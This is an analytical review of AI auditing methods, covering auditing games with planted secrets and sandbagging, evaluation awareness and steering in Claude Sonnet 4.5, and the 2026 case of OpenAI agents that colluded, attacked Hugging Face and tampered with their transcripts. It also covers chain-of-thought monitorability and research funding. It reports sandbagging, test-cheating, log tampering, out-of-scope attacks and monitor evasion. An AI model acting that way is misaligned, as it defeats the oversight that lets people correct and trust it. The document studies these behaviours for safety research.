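The agent often made poor use of good tools. It never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the model's response, it tended to supply opening words that the model would probably have produced anyway.

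Other tools distracted the auditing agent. Agents given summaries of conversations from Petri, the automated behavioural auditor, questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them spent those questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted fault. The summaries did help the agent detect deference to users who are wrong, which it found in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it found concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Steering models towards honesty caused a similar problem by producing confessions to faults the models didn't have.

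The third difficulty was getting from a clue to a hypothesis. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results without solving them. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

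The autoencoder was more useful on a model that expressed scepticism about AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with either of two black-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools on 12 models including this one, so the tools may work better on it than on other models.

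The most useful result for dividing a budget may be that the black-box tools improved when only the way the agent used them changed. White-box tools might gain as much from similar work, and a more capable agent might need less help. Until someone has done that work, we can't tell from a failed audit whether the tool lacks the evidence or presents it badly.

### Secrets that a model will not state

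In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues removed most of this difficulty by giving the auditor one piece of evidence at a time and asking it to guess. They trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it: one gave hints about a secret word, one followed an encoded instruction in the prompt, and one answered as though it knew the user's gender. The auditors were small models, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, because people may one day have to audit systems more capable than any model they trust.

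The table shows Cywiński and colleagues' results from asking for the secret directly, and Sheshadri and colleagues' overall results for their 56 models. The black-box figures for the 56 models come from the versions with generated prompts. The scores for the encoded instruction measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how close the best of five guesses came to the truth. The other figures are percentages of correct answers. Guessing the user's gender at random would give 50%.

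| Evidence given to the auditor | 56 models | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat or a single reply | 35.5% | 1.1% | 13.4 | 50.5% |
| Prefilling | 51.6% | 4.3% | 95.9 | 95.5% |
| Model writes the user's message | 53.2% | 7.2% | 96.8 | 97.7% |
| Model continues plain text | 58.0% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
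| Words read from activations | Little benefit | 4.1% | 52.2 | 66.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Little benefit | 2.9% | 42.5 | 87.0% |
| Search of the training data | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

White-box tools improved on the reply alone for all three secrets, but the best black-box tools did better still. The table also overstates how well the white-box tools would serve an auditor, because it shows the better of two versions for each secret, and an auditor who didn't know the secret wouldn't know which version to choose. For the autoencoder, written descriptions of the features worked better for gender (87.0%, compared with 60.7% for related words), while related words worked better for the encoded instruction (42.5%, compared with 26.3%).

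Almost no method recovered the secret word when the model was asked for it directly. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a question without representing the word internally, so the activations may contain no trace of it. When they asked for hints instead, the model had to use the word internally to answer. The autoencoder then raised the auditor's success from 42.1% to 84.7%. Applying the same tool to the original model, which had no secret, lowered the auditor's success, so the improvement came from the planted knowledge.

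### When some of the models are innocent

Every model in these comparisons had a planted fault, so an auditor who suspected every model would do well. That auditor would be of little use to a company whose models are mostly fine. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included models without the fault being tested for. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which deliberately did worse on certain tests. The other three performed normally, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

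After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, the auditing team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. The team then had another 80 person-hours in which it could train the models, and finished with two correct, the same score as flagging all five.

In this game, probes did better than black-box methods. The organisers had trained the models with planted faults to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes. Reading transcripts and varying prompts didn't expose them. A probe for deception correctly flagged one of them across many tests, but it also flagged odd behaviour in the models without planted faults, and the team couldn't tell which warnings to trust. This is weak support for Amodei's case for looking inside models, because the game had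 only one team and five models.

The most effective method was to train a model on a single correct answer from the test. This restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved normal models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend it for removing sandbagging. A developer who only needs to measure a model's abilities accurately may not need to know whether it was underperforming on purpose.

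### Explaining faults that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested white-box tools on behaviour that arose naturally. They ran models on prompts taken mostly from real conversations and had an AI investigator look for anything unexpected. In 26 of 30 replies explaining a short random-number function, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, so the original names had probably misled the model.

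Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of such experiments into a prediction task. An agent read the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of these tools improved predictions over reading the conversation alone for either target model, although all three had helped auditors find planted faults in earlier games.

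This result is harder to attribute to a weak agent than the one in Sheshadri and colleagues' study. The main agent was Claude Opus 4.8, and agents built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the tools. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 adjust the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, again without any gain.

The tools changed the agents' predictions, but the helpful changes and the misleading ones cancelled out. The tools' output usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. Among the claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output stated a causal link in only 0.6%. The agent could see that the model was representing "max", "min" and a range of numbers, but it could have guessed this from the conversation.

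This test leaves out two of the main uses of internal methods. The proposed edit specified which cause to consider, so the test couldn't show whether the tools would reveal a cause nobody had suspected. The agents could also only read activations, not change them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and copying activations between runs because an agent could have used them to run something close to the experiment it was supposed to predict. Circuit tracing relies on such interventions, so the result provides little evidence about it.

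The study also shows that the behavioural alternative has become cheap. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 edits and repeated sampling, costs about $1 to $2 in model fees. It gives a developer something to fix, though it doesn't explain how Gemma computes the range. To be worth using for this kind of question, a tool that examines the model's internals would have to be very cheap or find causes that the investigator misses.

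*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports similar weaknesses in activation oracles. Their answers were often too vague to be wrong, and the oracles confidently made up details when pressed for them. Some apparent successes came from paraphrasing text near the activation. Natural language autoencoders may have more room to improve. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether they could reveal, for example, that a hint had misled a model or that the model had made something up without saying so. Combining information from several layers and positions helped, and other changes reduced false claims. But training the autoencoder for longer sometimes made it worse at these audits, so a developer can't assume that more compute will solve the problem.

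### How far a planted fault resembles a real one

Planted faults may be too easy to find, because training on a narrow theme can leave a trace in a model's activations even on unrelated text, as the study of 33 such models showed. In an earlier draft of Cywiński and colleagues' paper, white-box tools did unrealistically well on the secret word because training had biased the models' activations towards it. The team then retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated conversation as secret-related material. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds more generally that the training method strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret such models. A white-box tool that succeeds on only one kind of planted fault may therefore be detecting only the traces left by that training.

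Audits of planted faults may also be unrealistically hard. In Taylor and colleagues' study, the organisers trained the models directly to sandbag, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that decided for itself to underperform might reveal this in its reasoning, though it might also adapt when auditors tried to catch it. Ordinary training might also not produce denials as persistent as those in Sheshadri and colleagues' hardest group.

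The organisers don't always know exactly what they have planted. When Sheshadri and colleagues checked their first set of models, they found that some carried on past the end of a reply and invented the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts they sampled, almost always with models that had the stronger secrecy training. They traced it to a mistake in the training data, fixed the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. An auditor who had reported the invented messages would have been marked wrong despite finding a real fault.

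All these models are also fairly small. Cywiński and colleagues worked with models of 9 and 70 billion parameters, and Taylor and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues both started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama. Larger models may hide things better or represent them more clearly, and we can't tell which from these games. The games are better evidence of how tools rank on a given kind of model than of how often an audit of a frontier model would succeed, and even the ranking changed when Taylor and colleagues' organisers disguised the outputs.

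None of the later comparisons in the table let auditors search the training data, so the question left by the first game remains open. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their training data and models, so other researchers could now give some agents only the data, some only the weights, and some both. The models trained on demonstrations would make the fairer test, because their data shows the behaviour without describing it.

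## Audits of new models and investigations of incidents

A developer auditing a new model before release doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it, so nobody can check the findings against a known answer, as the organisers of an auditing game can. Developers describe these audits in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. The 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the most informative for comparing methods, because the behavioural tests gave a result that the testers could not take at face value.

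### A model that noticed the tests

Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far less than earlier Claude models in tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes scenarios in which a model could blackmail people or sabotage research to achieve its goals. In about 52,000 runs, Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action twice.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. In about 13% of the conversations run by Anthropic's automated auditor, Sonnet 4.5 refused or objected for this reason. The UK AI Security Institute, using its own scenarios, found unprompted remarks about testing in 16.6% of runs, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research found clear references to testing in 58% of its runs, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. In at least some of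 Apollo's tests, Sonnet 4.5 was more honest when its reasoning showed high awareness, and Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

When the UK institute asked the model to say whether a situation was a test or real use, it did about as well as earlier models. The model may therefore have become more likely to mention that it was being tested, or to act on this, without having become better at recognising tests.

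Discarding every run in which the model mentions a test works only if the model always says when it suspects one. Outputs alone can't show whether it does, so Anthropic examined the model's internals before release. Anthropic believes nobody had done this before for a frontier language model.

### Turning the awareness down

Anthropic first used a sparse autoencoder to compare the finished model with a checkpoint from early in post-training. On invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, the feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" showed the largest increase in activity. The researchers measured activity only on the scenario text, so the increase could not simply reflect the model's own remarks. Features for word fragments and JavaScript code were also on the list of fast-growing features, so someone still had to pick out the ones that mattered.

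The researchers then steered the model away from 14 directions that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were autoencoder features. The other four were each the difference in activations between two short prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. Steering away from any of the 14 made the model remark on testing less in the invented scenarios, and steering away from some of them also made it misbehave.

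| Test | Runs with remarks about testing, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not stated |

If steering had removed all the awareness and changed nothing else, awareness would account for at least 70% of Sonnet 4.5's advantage over Sonnet 4 on the invented scenarios, but only a small part of it on research sabotage. Both assumptions may be wrong. Anthropic could not rule out that the directions it used for steering also contained something related to ethical behaviour. In one run, the steered model deleted incriminating files without the reasoning that normally comes before doing so, and Anthropic suggests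 that steering may have partly degraded its ability to reason.

The researchers checked whether any disturbance of the same size would cause misbehaviour. Steering with ten random autoencoder features produced no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that the effect was specific to the chosen features. It is weaker evidence for the prompt-pair directions, because the researchers did not match their strength to that of the random features. They also adjusted steering strengths by hand to get large effects. The 8–9% rate is the highest of 14 results, each based on 100 prompts. It shows that awareness probably affected behaviour, but it is a poor estimate of how often an unsuspecting Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave.

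Anthropic also looked for the effect in an unsteered model. It used 1,000 responses from the earlier checkpoint, because the finished model produced too few responses without remarks about testing. Among responses without such remarks, activity in the awareness features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance.

Anthropic concluded that awareness explained only some of the improvement. Steering had a larger effect on the earlier checkpoint, which suggests that later training also improved behaviour in ways unrelated to awareness. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the newsletter writer Zvi reached a similar conclusion because the model also improved in situations it could not have told apart from real use. When steering caused misbehaviour, the model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing its own goals.

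### Why two sentences were enough

Nanda uses this case to argue for pragmatic interpretability. In his account, ambitious reverse engineering was useless here, while subtracting the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts worked. Anthropic wanted to know how the model would behave if it took the scenario to be real, so the researchers had to change its apparent belief but did not need to know how that belief formed. They could write a pair of prompts in a minute and apply the resulting direction to every test, whereas tracing a circuit takes hours for each prompt.

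The system card credits complex methods more than Nanda does. In longer conversations with the automated auditor, at least two directions increased several kinds of bad behaviour: one from a prompt pair, and the autoencoder feature for fake or suspicious content. The autoencoder had also pointed to awareness without anyone specifying that concept, although the model's remarks had already given the researchers a strong hint. This fits Nanda's view that autoencoders are more useful for discovery than for work on a known concept.

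Anthropic reports no attempt to trace a circuit, so the case doesn't show that circuit tracing would have failed. The case also leaves open two explanations that circuits might help distinguish. Anthropic suspects that noticing a test simply makes the model's ethical principles more salient, but the model might instead work out what the testers want and supply it. Steering could produce the same figures in either case, though the second would be much more worrying. Anthropic says it doesn't understand the mechanism and suggests circuit-finding methods for future work.

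### What later system cards relied on

Evaluation awareness continued to complicate testing. In a passage of the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said it was withholding full results from the blackmail scenarios because it no longer trusted them to represent real behaviour. Anthropic repeated the steering experiment on Claude Opus 4.5. It also monitored the model's internal features to investigate cases in which the model had deceived people by omission.

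The table shows the kind of evidence behind some of the main findings in 2026 cards. The first row comes from *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, and the second from Anthropic's June card for Claude Sonnet 5. The other rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*.

| Model | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Almost no bias towards transcripts labelled as Claude's | Behavioural test |
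| Claude Sonnet 5 | Can largely tell tests from real use, with modest effects on behaviour | Written remarks and internal representations |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gets round restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol | Behavioural tests |
| GPT-6 Astra | About half as many serious flags as Sol in simulated coding work | AI monitor judging the chain of thought |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reasons about being tested more often than Sol in the same work | Chain of thought |
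| GPT-6 Astra | Harder to monitor than Sol | Success of monitors given the reasoning, the actions or both |

None of these findings came from circuit analysis, and only one relies on model internals. Nanda describes his interpretability team at Google DeepMind looking for odd behaviour in transcripts from Gemini 3's reinforcement learning, which is also behavioural work.

Behavioural tests may appear so often in the table because they find the most problems, or because every developer already has the software and staff to run them. The table does not show which explanation is right, because each developer chose its own tests and decided which results to publish. None of the findings comes from a comparison in which one team used internal tools and another spent the same time without them.

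OpenAI's results also show what can go wrong without a check like Anthropic's. In one set of cybersecurity tasks, a model could cheat by attacking a server outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. But Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of runs at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and said the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

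For the simulated coding work, OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that the difference isn't due to test awareness that the models put into words. Removing those tasks doesn't address unspoken awareness, however, and OpenAI's alignment section reports no steering experiment that does.

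The UK AI Security Institute ran into the same difficulty. In simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, but the institute doesn't yet know how far this influenced the model's actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the targets are fake, the result is much less alarming. Researchers could investigate this directly with the kind of steering Anthropic used.

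### Reading transcripts for a motive

Incidents outside the laboratory avoid part of this problem, because the harm is real whatever the model believed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents meant to work separately on a cybersecurity benchmark found a way to communicate and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI gave three outside researchers six days at its offices to study the agents' behaviour. Two worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third was Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the three researchers found in about 1,300 transcripts, all with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

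The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the benchmark's answers. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had found a way to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks. Their reasoning shows that they didn't use it because they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents kept searching because of this false belief, which would have been hard to infer from their actions alone.

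The agents' written reasoning also changed how the investigators interpreted signs of concealment. Many agents tried to alter the record of their own actions, but in every case that METR saw, their stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer rather than to hide from people. The agents showed no sign of disguising their reasoning, and wrote their tampering plans in the same transcripts they hoped to alter. This makes the reasoning more believable, though it may still have been incomplete.

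The investigators could not read this much text themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the analysis and checked what they could by hand. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

The interpretation was less reliable than the coverage. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also running on Sol, and METR could not rule out that Sol's analysis was deliberately misleading. Results also depended on the instructions. One classifier found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with transcripts, while earlier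 versions with looser criteria put the figure at around 50%. The transcripts are therefore better evidence that some agents had this motive than of how many did.

The larger gap is that nobody could test the explanation, because about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal model that OpenAI had since deactivated. In the study of Gemini and shutdown, researchers changed the instructions and the resistance disappeared. The equivalent here would be to tell the agents that the scorer didn't read transcripts and see whether they stopped looking for ways round it. METR also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, although one researcher noted that agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations.

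The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry needs investigators who can run the models, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the data and retrain the models. This would combine behavioural experiments with training-data attribution, and much of it requires the developer's cooperation.

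OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR stands by its conclusions but says that some of its drafting decisions took into account the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called the terms extremely restrictive.

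### When the reasoning reveals less

Eight days after METR's report, OpenAI announced that Astra's chain of thought was substantially less useful for monitoring than those of earlier models. OpenAI measures this by giving an AI monitor the reasoning, the actions or both, and checking how much of the misbehaviour it catches. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's finding that monitors did significantly worse with Astra than with Sol at most output lengths, even when they saw everything. Seeing the actions therefore did not make up for what the reasoning left out.

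According to OpenAI, the UK institute's tests suggest that the length of task Astra can manage without writing any reasoning may have grown about tenfold. Astra can also control its chain of thought much better than Sol, scoring 60.9% on OpenAI's measure of this ability compared with Sol's 16.1%, according to Forkast. This is worse for monitoring, although Forkast calls it an improvement. OpenAI had earlier found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, and took this as a reason to trust monitoring.

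Most of the evidence concerns what Astra can do when asked. When told to underperform on a test without being noticed, it could evade monitors designed to catch this. In one evaluation, just learning that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write disproportionately less of it. OpenAI saw no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, so evasion may be limited to tasks that Astra can do with little written reasoning. None of this shows that Astra evades monitors without being asked.

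OpenAI is still investigating why Astra has greater control over its reasoning, but is quite confident that changes to the architecture are not the cause. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before writing anything. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes several safety experts who worry less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies may take the technique so far that nobody can read a model's reasoning.

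A decline in monitorability also weakens evidence that developers already use. In the simulated coding work, OpenAI's monitor identified misalignment by judging the chain of thought, and it raised 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra on the same 54,218 tasks. If the monitor caught only half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, Astra would get about 37 flags even if it behaved as badly as Sol. Lower monitorability probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because actions such as deleting a user's data are visible without the chain of thought, but it could explain some of Astra's apparent improvement. The problem is worse for sandbagging, which is hard to spot from actions alone.

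OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the results underline the need to audit models by means other than reading their reasoning, and the system card mentions monitoring activations as one possibility. The best argument for monitoring activations comes from Sonnet 4.5, because steering changed its behaviour even in a case where it had not mentioned a test. A model also has activations even when it writes nothing down. The case for some method that reads internals is stronger now than when developers could count on readable reasoning.

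It doesn't follow that current internal methods can replace behavioural ones. Anthropic knew it was looking for evaluation awareness, so it could write two sentences that differed in that respect. To build a probe for the motive in the Hugging Face attack, somebody would have had to guess in advance that the agents held a false belief about a scorer. That idea came instead from the agents' written reasoning. Natural language autoencoders might suggest such ideas, but their output can also include fabrications.

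Reverse engineering may be most useful when a model does a short computation without writing it down, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku chose its rhymes in advance. No developer has yet reported using reverse engineering to settle a question about the alignment of a new model.

The commentary *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do its current job. If so, researchers have limited time to use readable reasoning to test replacements for this monitoring. Transcripts like those METR studied include written motives, so a team could give a probe or an activation translator only the activations and check its answers against the text.

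## How laboratories and funders have divided people and money

Whether anyone tests replacements for readable reasoning depends on what employers and funders pay researchers to do. A few laboratories and foundations make most of these decisions, and they announce changes of direction more readily than they disclose headcounts or budgets. We therefore know when they made several important decisions, but can only estimate how many people work on each method.

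### Google DeepMind changes direction

Google DeepMind has explained its choices in the most detail. In an early progress update, its mechanistic interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study their basic science. The team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders. On 26 March 2025, after autoencoders had performed poorly compared with linear probes, the team announced that it was lowering the priority of this research.

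Smith and colleagues put fundamental research on autoencoders aside only "for the moment" and kept them as a tool. They said they might return to that research if they found an especially important and tractable question, or if somebody made significant progress on autoencoders' main flaws. In the meantime they planned to study what fine-tuning changes inside a model (model diffing), models that researchers had trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering.

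They thought the transcoders used in circuit tracing might never make a major difference either. Anthropic published its circuit-tracing study of Haiku in the same month, so two leading laboratories were making opposite decisions about investing in closely related tools.

Smith and colleagues didn't say how many people changed projects, but their announcement has eight authors, which suggests that the decision directly affected a small group. The announcement may have mattered more as advice to other researchers. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had over-invested in autoencoders, and wanted others to spend less time on small gains in reconstruction and more on the flaws that make autoencoders fail at useful tasks.

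The March decision was part of a longer change. On 24 February, Nanda had shared an advertisement for applied interpretability researchers at the laboratory. By July, when Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda had stopped hoping to reverse engineer models completely. In December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out a new programme for the whole team, which now picks problems directly relevant to safety and judges its work by results on measurable tasks. The team called ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and did not want it to stop, but thought an additional researcher would usually have more impact doing pragmatic work. It invited others in companies and universities to join in.

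Since then the team's name has been a poor guide to its work. Google DeepMind says that the new programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability and that it doesn't particularly care what the team is called. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's study of Gemini and shutdown relied on changing prompts and reading outputs. János Kramár, another author of the March announcement, was first author of the 2026 paper on probes that detect misuse of Gemini. Counting these researchers as reverse engineers because of their team's name would misstate how effort is divided.

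### Teams at Anthropic and OpenAI

Arb Research's review lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic as of late 2025. Chris Olah leads interpretability, Jack Lindsey leads "model psychiatry" and Sam Bowman leads alignment evaluations. Lindsey's team, whose name suggests the study of behaviour, has done some of Anthropic's best-known work on internals. He was the first author of the circuit study of Haiku, and Google DeepMind credits his team with steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its awareness of being tested.

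Having separate teams may still affect which methods survive. A laboratory with one interpretability team can change its whole programme with one decision, as Google DeepMind did. At Anthropic, if Lindsey's team changed direction, Olah's could carry on tracing circuits. Separate teams protect slow research from being dropped after a run of bad results, but they could also keep a failing programme going for longer.

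OpenAI's interpretability group is part of its Safety Systems department, which also has groups for robustness, pretraining safety and safety oversight. In late 2025, Arb Research reported that OpenAI was also setting up a team for misalignment research. Arb found no public alignment agenda and no named successor to Superalignment, OpenAI's former team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people.

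OpenAI has published work in several of the four families, including the weight-sparse models and the persona study. Arb Research also lists a 2025 OpenAI paper on whether training data influences small and large models in the same way. This matters for attribution because small models take much less compute to retrain.

This variety may not reflect a plan. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying he rarely gets to have anybody work on anything, because researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". If he is right, the division of effort at OpenAI depends at least as much on whom it hires as on what its managers decide.

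All these teams are small compared with their companies. Arb Research estimates that safety staff make up less than 5% of Anthropic, less than 3% of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, less than 2% of Meta and less than 1% of xAI. These upper limits cover every type of safety work. Arb Research gives no headcount for any single team, so we can't tell whether Olah's team is larger than Lindsey's. The team descriptions date from late 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and gave every laboratory a reason to reconsider its priorities.

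Goodfire and Transluce also do research outside the large laboratories. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is on Arb Research's list of funders for work on causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, builds AI systems that explain other AI systems. Its funders include Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, and two of OpenAI's co-founders, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. Zaremba also runs the AI safety grant programme of the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI. Because there are so few funders, one person's view of which methods work can affect several organisations.

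### Counting people and papers

The best available count of people by method comes from the same review, in which Arb Research sorted technical safety work under headings and estimated the FTEs for most of them. The 2025 edition, the third in an annual series, appears to be the latest. The table shows ten headings that correspond fairly well to the four families of methods. The last column is my own classification.

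| Heading in the review | FTEs | Papers and posts | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | 33 | Mechanistic |
| Sparse coding, including sparse autoencoders | 50–100 | 44 | Mechanistic |
| Causal abstractions | 10–30 | 3 | Mechanistic |
| Monitoring concepts | 50–100 | 11 | Representation-level |
| Activation engineering, including steering | 20–100 | 15 | Representation-level |
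| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 | 11 | Representation-level |
| Data attribution | 30–60 | 12 | Training-data attribution |
| Model values | 30 | 14 | Behavioural |
| Emergent misalignment | 10–50 | 17 | Behavioural |
| Model psychopathology (odd behaviours) | 5–20 | 9 | Behavioural |

Reverse engineering has the most people of any heading, but sparse coding has more papers with about half as many people. At the midpoint of each range, sparse coding has about 0.6 papers per FTE and reverse engineering has about 0.2. A funder who measured effort in papers would think sparse coding was the larger field.

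Paper counts are also a bad measure of support for a method. The 44 entries for sparse coding include Kantamneni and colleagues' negative results and a paper showing that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Some of the listed work must have begun before Google DeepMind's announcement in March. The high count therefore doesn't show that the field ignored the advice to invest less.

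Whether mechanistic work comes first depends on how we group the headings. The next table gives FTEs for three groupings, with papers in brackets.

| Grouping | Mechanistic | Representation-level | Behavioural | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 160–330 (80) | 80–250 (37) | 45–100 (40) | 30–60 (12) |
| Sparse coding moved to representation-level | 110–230 (36) | 130–350 (81) | 45–100 (40) | 30–60 (12) |
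| Four types of evaluation added to behavioural | 160–330 (80) | 80–250 (37) | 145–360 (80) | 30–60 (12) |

The second grouping puts representation-level methods first. It is reasonable because people often use autoencoder features as directions for detecting or steering a concept. However, Arb Research files Ameisen and colleagues' *Circuit Tracing* under sparse coding, so this grouping also removes one of the year's most prominent pieces of reverse engineering from the mechanistic total. If sparse coding stays where it was, the mechanistic total includes work that uses autoencoders only to steer models or to erase concepts from them.

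The third grouping adds the review's headings for evaluations of deception, scheming, sandbagging and situational awareness to the behavioural total. That total then matches the mechanistic one in papers and is slightly higher at the midpoint of the FTE range. This counts behavioural methods generously, because some of these evaluations vary a model's situation to find out why it deceives, but others only measure how often it does so on a fixed set of tasks.

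Some papers also appear under more than one heading. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* and at least two other entries are listed under both concept monitoring and lie detectors, so the representation-level total of 37 includes at most 34 distinct papers. OpenAI's persona study appears under emergent misalignment, character training and model diffing. I counted it once in my table, as behavioural work, although it was a study of internals.

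Double counting of people is harder to correct. Nanda's name appears under five interpretability headings. In principle, each heading could include a fifth of his time, but nobody has published such a breakdown. I left the review's headings for "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability out of the table. Both list the same ten people and give the same estimate of 30–60 FTEs, so adding the two estimates would very probably count the same work twice.

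The review's 14 headings under interpretability add up to between 384 and 934 FTEs, while Goodfire's guess is fewer than 150 full-time people. Some of the difference could be because many academics work on interpretability part time and Arb Research uses a broad definition that includes data attribution. But the difference is so large that I wouldn't use the sum as an estimate of the field's size.

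Arb Research calls its review shallow. Its researchers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and mostly captured work that had already led to a paper or post. Their estimate for activation engineering ranges from 20 to 100 FTEs. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, paid for the review. The funder and the people who might criticise its choices therefore rely on the same source, though this is no reason to think the numbers are biased.

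Despite these problems, attribution comes last in all three groupings. The low estimate for reverse engineering and sparse coding combined is more people than the high estimate for behavioural work on values, emergent misalignment and odd behaviours. All of these groups are much smaller than the one training models to behave well, which Arb Research estimates at more than 500 FTEs.

### Two thirds for evaluations

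Funders describe their grants in terms that fit the four families even less well. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a LessWrong post from 25 October 2024, sorted the public grants database of Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) by research area. It found $28 million in grants for technical AI safety in 2024 up to that point, of which 68%, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. The other $9 million went to interpretability, robustness, value alignment, forecasting, training programmes and several other areas.

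Most of the evaluation grants came from a call for benchmarks, which measure what models can do, so their two-thirds share of the money cannot all be counted as funding for behavioural methods of understanding models. Open Philanthropy, for example, granted $1,052,500 to the Algorithmic Research Group for evaluations of language models' abilities. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* (defun, 2024) quotes another grant, of $1,045,620 to Princeton University, for a benchmark of how well AI agents do software engineering.

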